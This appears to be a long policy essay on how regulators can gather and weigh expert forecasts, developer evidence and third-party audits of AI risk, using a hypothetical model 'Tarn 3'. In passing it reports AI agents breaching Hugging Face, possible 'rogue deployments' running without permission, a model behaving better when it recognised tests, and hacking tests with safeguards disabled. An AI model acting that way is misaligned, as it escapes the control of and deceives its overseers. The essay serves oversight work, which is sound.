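In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The organisers usually repeat this for several rounds, and they don't use scores. In an early trial that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360.

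Anonymity removes the advantage that a confident or senior expert has in a joint court session. A young researcher can contradict the head of a laboratory without either knowing who the other is. But anonymity also hides conflicts of interest from the other participants, so the organisers need to collect declarations themselves.

When the experts' estimates narrow between rounds, the change is hard to interpret, because some experts change their answers after reading a better argument and others because they dislike being the odd one out. If the majority is wrong, those who change their answers to fit in make the group more certain of its mistake. The regulator should keep the first-round answers and ask everyone who changed theirs to explain why.

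### Cooke's classical model

In 1991, Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, published a method for establishing each expert's record immediately. Besides the questions of interest, experts answer test questions from the same field whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The truth should have a 5% chance of being below the low figure, 50% for the middle and 95% for the high. These figures create four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

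The calibration score compares those shares with what happened. If *pᵢ* is the share of true answers that should fall in bin *i* and *sᵢ* is the share that did, the mismatch is *I* = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*). The score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. For *N* questions, this is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*NI*. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that a perfectly calibrated expert would rarely do so badly.

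The information score is higher for narrower ranges. If bin *i* covers a share *rᵢ* of all the plausible values, the score for one question is Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*rᵢ*), and the organisers average it over all questions. An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

Suppose the regulator asks two experts what percentage of attacks got past the filters on each of ten earlier models. The true answers are 15, 32, 43, 45, 48, 52, 55, 57, 68 and 85. To keep the arithmetic short, both experts give 50 as their middle figure every time, and the plausible values run from 0 to 100.

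| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| Low and high figures | 20 and 80 | 40 and 60 |
| True answers in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Calibration × information | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Share of the weight | 62% | 38% |

The confident expert's ranges missed four answers out of ten, when they should have missed about one, but the expert still received a fair amount of weight because the ranges were narrow. If the cautious expert puts the chance of a lasting bypass of Tarn 3's filters at 30% and the confident one puts it at 10%, the weighted estimate is 22%, close to the simple average of 20%. With twenty test questions and the same proportions in each bin, the confident expert's calibration score would fall to 0.006 and their share of the weight to 5%, and the combined estimate would be 29%. Ten questions are therefore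 barely enough to identify an overconfident expert.

### Whether the weights improve the answer

Performance weights look good on the questions used to set them. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, tested them on held-back questions in 2008 and found no clear advantage over weighting everyone equally. Abigail Colson and Cooke replied with a larger test, *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), which covered 33 studies. They set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, as measured by the calibration score multiplied by the information score.

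Cooke was testing his own method, but the paper openly reports that its advantage comes from informativeness. The performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, while their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. A regulator worried about false reassurance may not want that trade-off, since a narrow range that misses the truth can do more harm than a wide one that contains it. Equal weights seem a sensible default unless the test questions show that some experts are badly overconfident.

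Performance weighting can also give nearly all the influence to one or two people, and one of them may work for Tarn. Test questions may not reveal that person's bias. An engineer might answer accurately about other companies' models, where they have nothing at stake, and still favour Tarn when assessing Tarn 3. The regulator should include questions about Tarn's earlier models and compare the two sets of answers. Since the engineer may already know Tarn's past results, those questions should concern results that nobody has yet.

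### Advocates and evaluators in earthquake studies

In the 1980s, two groups estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States: Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. Both consulted panels of experts, but their results for some sites were very different. The commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out why. In 1997 it concluded that much of the problem was how the studies had handled their experts, and proposed a new process.

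SSHAC gives experts different roles. A proponent argues for a particular model of, say, how strongly the ground will shake. A resource expert supplies data without arguing for a conclusion. An evaluator questions both and then builds a probability distribution that represents the "center, body, and range" of informed technical opinion, including minority views that the evidence can support. Evaluators must do this even if they favour a particular model themselves. The same person may be a proponent in one session and an evaluator in another, but must make clear which role they are playing.

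In the more demanding versions of the process, the participants hold a series of workshops where they first identify the important issues and data, then hear proponents challenge each other's models, and finally examine how the evaluators' provisional judgments affect the estimated hazard. A peer review panel follows the work from the start and checks whether the science is sound and whether the evaluators considered the whole range of views.

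In the Tarn 3 dispute, the engineer who thinks 2% of split attacks would succeed and the critic who thinks 20% would both be proponents. An evaluator might find the engineer's evidence better but not decisive, and give 50% weight to a success rate of 2%, 30% to an intermediate figure of 8% and 20% to the critic's 20%. The average is 7.4%, but the regulator would see the whole distribution, including the one-in-five chance that the critic is right. The weights reflect the evidence for each view, not the number of people who hold it, so hiring more engineers to repeat Tarn's argument wouldn't change them.

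After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had American plants reassess their earthquake hazard, and plants in the western states used SSHAC studies for this. Both the regulator and the industry it regulates have therefore accepted the process. Its accuracy is much harder to judge, because the earthquakes that matter most may come less than once in 10,000 years, and SSHAC doesn't require evaluators to answer test questions. The process is also slow. A study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States that began in 2008 took more than three years.

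### The 2022 tournament and its misses

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts between June and October 2022. It rewarded participants for accurate predictions and for explanations that made other people's predictions more accurate. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at about 0.4%.

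Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to four AI results that later happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
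| Its actual score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its actual score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts, close to the worst possible score of 1. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, so they were less accurate on AI and more accurate on carbon capture. That looks more like a general expectation of slow change than special insight into either subject.

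Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, though taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Short-term accuracy did not correlate significantly with views on existential risk, so a regulator who kept only the tournament's best short-term forecasters would have no reason to expect a higher or lower estimate of catastrophe. However, the sample is small, and the four AI questions are hardly independent, since one unexpected burst of progress could have thrown off the forecasts on all four.

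### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a monthly survey of experts and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered that round. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers.

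The May and June 2026 round asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

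| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This format separates forecasts about technology from forecasts about harm, so a regulator who thinks the panel underrates AI progress can read the second row and still use the panel's judgment about danger. The Forecasting Research Institute also used a similar design in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic if AI achieved certain test results. The experts expected the risk to rise substantially. A regulator could run the same tests on a new model and look up the matching forecast.

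The panel seems to underestimate AI, as the tournament's participants did. In the spring of 2026, panelists forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

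Question wording has also caused problems. LEAP asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and the first report treated the answers as probabilities of each outcome. But someone can be certain that progress will be slow and still expect a third of the panel to disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report after readers pointed this out, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

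Even a well-worded question can miss what people care about. The median panellist gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the Commerce Department issued the order that took Fable 5 off the market. The order didn't count because the question covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had released the model three days earlier.

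### The MIT Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. The study ran three rounds of questions between September and November 2025, and 214 experts finished all three. Participants rated 24 kinds of AI risk, but judged severity only for those they said they knew about. For 18 of the 24, they gave an average probability of at least 10% to a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new precautions. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or skill at hacking. That estimate fell to 12% with practical, cost-effective precautions.

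LEAP's median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, about a seventieth of the Delphi study's 21.5%. Most of that gap could come from definitions. LEAP defines a catastrophe as an event that kills about 800 million people. The Delphi study's threshold was a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses or some comparable harm to society, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify. The Delphi study also reported averages, whereas LEAP reported medians. If nine experts say 1% and the tenth says 60%, the median is 1% and the average is 6.9%. A regulator should get the definition and each expert's answer before concluding that two panels disagree.

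Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had no record of accurate forecasting and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Asking participants only about their own specialities could raise the estimates further. The researchers could track responses to 826 of their invitations, and only 163 of those people completed the survey. The study also didn't weight anyone by performance, so although its procedure protects against domineering colleagues, it wouldn't correct for an unusually worried sample.

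### People inside and outside developers

Neither panel supports a firm comparison between frontier developers' staff and everyone else. Only nine of the Delphi participants worked for frontier AI companies. The panel's average of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities came from about 120 people, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. With the same spread of opinion, an average from nine people would have a margin of about 17 points, which could hide a large difference. LEAP has more people from industry, but its industry category includes much more than frontier developers.

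Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, provides some evidence on how well developers' leaders forecast by comparing predictions with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did better, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers predicted when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, and their median date was about 2054. But OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

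Todd scored the forecasts informally, and he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he was already committed to a view. Still, if he is right, a rule excluding people with a financial stake would have removed some of the most accurate forecasters. Company leaders also know what their laboratories are building and decide when to release it, which gives them an advantage separate from forecasting skill. Accurate forecasts of what AI can do also don't guarantee accurate estimates of how much harm it will cause.

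Not all AI company leaders give low estimates of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites a 25% estimate of human extinction within the next few decades from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, against LEAP experts' 2% for a global AI catastrophe by 2050. One chief executive doesn't represent all insiders, but a regulator shouldn't assume that every developer's estimate of danger is too low. Future panels could settle much of the question of how insiders' estimates differ by recruiting about fifty developer employees, guaranteeing them anonymity and publishing their answers separately.

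### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next five years at 0.1% and another puts it at 5%. If nothing happens, their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0025, where lower is better. This outcome should barely change anyone's mind about which expert is right, because the second also thought it 95% likely. It favours the first expert's estimate by a factor of only 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05. If the catastrophe does happen, the scores come too late to be useful. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, likewise argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

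A regulator can score forecasts of smaller events, such as how many serious AI-assisted attacks occur in a year or how long a new filter works before someone bypasses it. These events are closer to the decision about Tarn 3 than extinction is, and a good record of forecasting them deserves some weight. Such a record is much weaker evidence that an expert can forecast unprecedented disasters, as the lack of correlation in the tournament suggests.

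Weighting also can't remove a bias that the whole panel shares, just as adding insiders didn't remove their shared bias in the earlier calculation. If every expert underestimates how fast AI will improve, the best-scoring expert may be the one who underestimates it least. The regulator could recruit people with different backgrounds, such as insurers and police investigators, and compare every panel's forecasts with a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

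### AI systems as forecasters

An AI forecaster has no shares or career to protect, and the best ones are now about as accurate as professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap small enough to be chance (*p* = 0.935). A year earlier they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system. A team of all 274 systems trailed by 12 points, so a regulator needs to choose good forecasters rather than just add more.

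The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, although the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes such claims, saying that AI systems haven't equalled superforecasters in the firm's own client work, though it acknowledges that the sample is small. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in that conclusion.

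These contests mostly use questions that resolve within months. A regulator needs to know what would happen if it approved a model and what would happen if it didn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. Answers to these questions are difficult to test because only one of the two futures occurs.

Neutrality is a bigger problem. xAI and Google DeepMind were among the developers whose systems had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The institute's automated dashboard of AI risk takes the median forecast of four models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. In September 2026 its median forecast was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, three times the LEAP experts' figure. The individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That doesn't show that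 either company influenced the result, but whoever chooses the model could change the answer by a factor of five.

The models may also make the same mistakes, since developers train them on much of the same text. Four forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as only about 1.2 independent forecasters under the formula used for the Fable letter.

A regulator could test for favouritism by giving a model the same case file several times with only the developer's name changed. If an OpenAI model gave a lower risk estimate whenever the file named OpenAI, the regulator would have evidence of bias that no disclosure form could provide. Old or invented cases would work best, because a model might recognise a famous case even with the name changed.

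Tarn would probably object if the regulator sent Tarn's confidential test results to a rival's servers. The regulator could run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, although that model's developer might also compete with Tarn. Whichever model it uses, the regulator should apply the same rules as for a human expert, publicly declaring who built the model and giving it test questions. It can also ask the model the same question in a hundred different wordings, more than a human expert would tolerate, and see how much the estimate changes.

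## Getting evidence that only the developer holds

Panels, hearings and forecasts can only draw on the evidence available to them, and the developer of a new model holds nearly all the evidence about it. Suppose an independent statistician opens an ordinary account and asks Tarn 3 to break into the test network, and it refuses every time. The statistician can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the filters blocked the request, which will matter a great deal if someone later gets past the filters. Tarn's safeguards engineer, who owns shares in the company, knows the answer from running the model with the filters off. The regulator needs a way to learn what the engineer found without having to accept the engineer's conclusion about the risk.

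### What an assessor needs to see

An assessor who wants to know how dangerous a model would be if its safeguards failed has to test a version without them. The assessor also needs the complete test logs, because a developer can run more tests than it reports. Suppose 5% of attacks get past Tarn's filters. A batch of 30 attempts has a 21% chance of containing no successes. If Tarn runs five batches, there is a 70% chance that at least one contains no successes, and Tarn could truthfully publish only that batch. The full log of 150 attempts would probably contain around seven or eight successes.

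Training records can show whether the model had already seen the test questions, which would inflate its scores. Incident reports show how it behaved inside the company before anyone outside could use it. Interviews can show whether staff follow the written release policy.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an assessor can be right about the system tested but still wrong about the company. Tarn might offer its public model for testing while its staff use a stronger one with fewer limits. It might loosen a filter the week after the test. Two components that are safe separately might be dangerous when someone connects them. Or Tarn might protect its product well but its model files badly, and a thief could then run Tarn 3 with no filters.

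### The party system in air accident investigations

The people who know most about why an aircraft crashed often work for the company that built it or the airline that flew it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates these accidents, uses their knowledge through its "party system". It invites manufacturers, airlines, unions and others directly connected to the accident to become parties and supply technical specialists. These specialists join working groups on subjects such as engines or flight controls and help gather and check facts under a government investigator. Lawyers and insurers can't take part. The parties may propose findings, but the NTSB's staff do the analysis and its board members vote on the probable cause. If a company won't cooperate, the NTSB can subpoena its records.

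The 1994 crash of a USAir Boeing 737 near Pittsburgh, which killed 132 people, shows why the NTSB needs the parties' help but doesn't let them write the finding. Two years into the investigation, Boeing engineers studying data from a test of the rudder's control valve discovered that a jam could make the rudder move the opposite way from the pilot's command. Boeing still argued that nothing proved the rudder had malfunctioned, and that the pilots might have moved it themselves. In 1999 the NTSB concluded that the rudder had most likely reversed.

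*Safety in the Skies*, a RAND study for the NTSB published in 2000, criticised the party system. Parties to a major crash investigation usually face lawsuits over the crash, which gives them a reason to steer the investigation. RAND thought the NTSB had too few staff to check them properly in the most complex cases and wanted it to make more use of independent experts from universities and government laboratories. The NTSB opened a training academy in 2003 and revised its investigation rules in 2017, but it kept the party system and still decides case by case whether to bring in independent experts. It does discipline parties, and in 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to the information it was gathering about a door panel that had blown off an Alaska Airlines jet, after the company told reporters about the investigation.

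An AI regulator could divide the work the same way. Its investigator would choose the tests, Tarn's engineers would help run them and explain the results, and the regulator would write the finding. But an air crash usually involves several companies that can blame one another, so each has a reason to check the others' claims. Tarn is the only company involved before a release, so the regulator would have to add an opponent, such as the security testers it might hire for a hearing. The system fits incidents better than pre-release tests. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, both companies had evidence and neither had an interest in taking all the blame.

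### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit for frontier developers. Higher levels require more access and leave less room for error or deceit.

| Level | Duration | Access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Skills that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
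| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of training and test logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years | All models and training data, with authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

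They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels infeasible but thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They call the costs very uncertain.

At level 1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust, so they could easily miss Tarn's four unpublished batches. Level 2 is designed to catch such selective reporting, but it takes months, while the Fable order lasted 18 days. As a partial solution, Brundage and colleagues suggest examining different things at different intervals. Auditors could inspect Tarn's security, record-keeping and release procedures once or twice a year, then examine only the new model in the weeks before a release. They would also state the conditions on which each finding depends, such as a particular filter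 setting, and the finding would lapse if Tarn changed them.

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. Companies planning a merger often show their secrets only to a "clean team" whose members stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. AI auditors could work under similar restrictions, at the developer's offices or on monitored computers. The arrangement should also keep the auditor's tests secret, because a developer that can see them can train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that hides each side's secrets from the other, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

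### When the developer refuses

If a developer refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, that is, to count the refusal against the company. They would allow arbitration when the two sides disagree. They cite two accounting standards as precedents, but those standards are milder. An accountant who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, without assuming that the missing records prove fraud.

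A refusal is stronger evidence of a problem when companies with nothing to hide rarely refuse. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Tarn's logs contain a serious problem. If companies with a problem refuse 60% of the time and companies without one refuse 30% of the time to protect trade secrets, a refusal raises the chance to 33%. If the regulator offers a secure room and confidentiality agreements, so that only 5% of companies without a problem still refuse, a refusal raises the chance to 75% instead. The regulator should therefore address legitimate objections before it treats a refusal as evidence.

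The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by its member developers, is more cautious. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessment can complement a developer's internal safety work but doesn't replace it. Assessors can repeat a developer's tests, apply their own methods or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Developers engage them at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals" and give them only the information they need.

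A good reason to limit access is that every extra person with access to a model's files is another target for thieves. Brundage and colleagues also accept that access should be proportionate to the risk, but they differ from the Forum over who decides what access is necessary. Under the Forum's approach Tarn would decide, and an assessor who didn't know about the other four batches wouldn't know to ask for them. The Forum says its document mainly describes its members' current practice and doesn't set standards, so a regulator shouldn't treat it as an impartial account of how much access is enough.

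### Testers and whistleblowers without permission

Some evidence reaches the public only because someone acts without the developer's permission. An outside researcher who tries to get past a model's filters usually breaks the terms of service, and the developer can close the account or threaten to sue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, recommends a "safe harbor", or legal protection for outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would limit this protection to people who act in good faith and follow established practices, so that it doesn't excuse careless or malicious hacking. A safe harbor for Tarn 3 could require researchers to report a bypass to Tarn and the regulator before publishing it. It wouldn't give researchers the logs or the unfiltered model, but they could test claims about the public version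 without Tarn deciding who gets to do so.

Employees can reveal what no outsider would know to request. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the policy after Vox reported it. Bommasani and colleagues recommended clear protection for whistleblowers. In September 2025, California passed a law that bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. An engineer on another team who came across Tarn's unpublished batches would have to rely on older, more general laws.

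Whistleblowers have stakes too, which may include a grudge or strong views about AI. These matter less if the regulator treats the report as a lead and then demands the documents. The biggest weakness of whistleblowing is that employees can report only what they see, so their silence is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

### What outside checks have involved so far

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's assessments of its own models. For the first, in October 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. Its main concern was that the model might have recognised the tests and behaved better during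 them.

Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR again accepted the conclusion but said Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on evidence from the sabotage review. For that earlier review, Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions and shown METR five passages redacted from the public version of that report.

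These reviews show that an assessor can depend on a developer for access and still criticise it in public. But in both 2026 reviews, METR's confidence was based partly on what had happened since the model's release. It said it would have been less sure about sabotage if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A regulator deciding whether to release Tarn 3 would have no such evidence, so the same review would justify less confidence.

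METR set its own questions in a larger pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission, but couldn't make these deployments highly robust. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact their own confidential information, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR telling anyone.

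METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and it challenged redactions only when they seemed important. For a regulator, a bigger problem is that companies can leave without readers being told. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published results will make the industry look better than it is, and readers can't tell whether this has happened. Naming the participants at the start would solve this, though fewer companies might join.

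METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI let three investigators into its offices for six days after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI first agreed to two days, then invited them back twice when the data proved insufficient. They couldn't question the model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. METR said that, apart from what the report noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigators came at OpenAI's invitation, which an NTSB investigator would not have needed. The Decoder reported that METR has since listed what such investigations require, including the models themselves, full transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data.

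Developers also have internal bodies that can ask for outside scrutiny. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, had the power to request an external review of the August 2026 risk report, but had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help and without a route that the testers had planted. Before Astra's release, OpenAI had said that its preliminary tests could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new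 kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. Nobody was defending AISI's network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

Another outside tester, Irregular, got a different result on that point. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could threaten real systems but did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened", and the setup error also makes AISI's result less decisive. The obvious next step would be for each to run the other's test.

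Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments rely on public information and products anyone can use, with no special access. Such assessments need nobody's permission, so they are useful for checking a developer's public claims, but they can't reveal unpublished results.

### Government testing institutes

A government institute doesn't depend on a developer's business, and a law could give it the power to demand evidence, but it also needs independence from the rest of the government. In 2026, the US centre CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing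 its research. Its budget of $10 million was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that three senior officials would move there. A White House official said this would fix coordination problems with the Commerce Department. That may be true, and the move might also get test results to decision-makers sooner. But the White House also wants American companies to lead in AI, and outsiders can't see whether it has influenced a finding that the centre never publishes.

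The British institute has more money and still publishes, but it isn't independent of ministers either. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the institute as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

In 1974, Congress addressed a similar problem in aviation by removing the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, which houses the agency that regulates airlines. The board's five members serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. These protections did not stop President Trump from dismissing the board's vice chairman in 2025. Requiring an AI institute to publish its findings by a set date, except for details that would help an attacker, would at least make interference easier to notice.

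## Choosing and paying the assessors

An assessor who sees all the necessary evidence may still read it in the developer's favour if the developer chose them, pays them and decides whether to hire them again. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that outside evaluations usually happen because a developer agrees to them or commissions and pays for them. Either way, the developer controls the terms. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, so they would benefit from rules that gave outsiders more power, but few people dispute their description.

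### What an unfavourable report costs

Suppose Tarn pays a testing firm called Calder $500,000 to assess Tarn 3, whatever Calder reports. Tarn also plans six more assessments over the next three years, worth $3 million in total. If Calder's report is favourable, there is a 90% chance that Tarn will give Calder that work, so Calder's expected future income from Tarn is $2.7 million. If the report is unfavourable, the chance falls to 40% and the expected income to $1.2 million. An unfavourable report therefore reduces Calder's expected income by $1.5 million, three times the fee.

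Other developers may notice too. If two of them have as much work to offer as Tarn, and each becomes ten percentage points less likely to hire Calder, Calder loses another $600,000. The loss is much smaller for a firm with other options. If Calder's staff could earn 80% as much from banks or hospitals, losing Tarn's work would cost it only $300,000. Specialist assessors seldom have such alternatives. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on testing frontier AI for safety, mostly at small nonprofits and government institutes. Even assessors that charge nothing depend on developers for access to the next model.

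Tarn can also get a lenient report even if every assessor is honest, much as each side in a hearing can pick its most favourable witness. If honest estimates average 30%, with the same spread as in that example, Tarn could talk to three firms, hire the least worried and expect an estimate of about 22%. Paying the fee in advance would not prevent this, because the bias comes from Tarn's choice of firm.

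### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They left 240 under the old system and randomly selected 233 for a new one, which had several parts:

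- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditors' visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

The engineers also took measurements at plants under the old system, so the researchers could see how inaccurate its reports were. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true share was 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit.

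Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard. Many auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants under the new system, enough to move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of regulatory action once the regulator received accurate readings.

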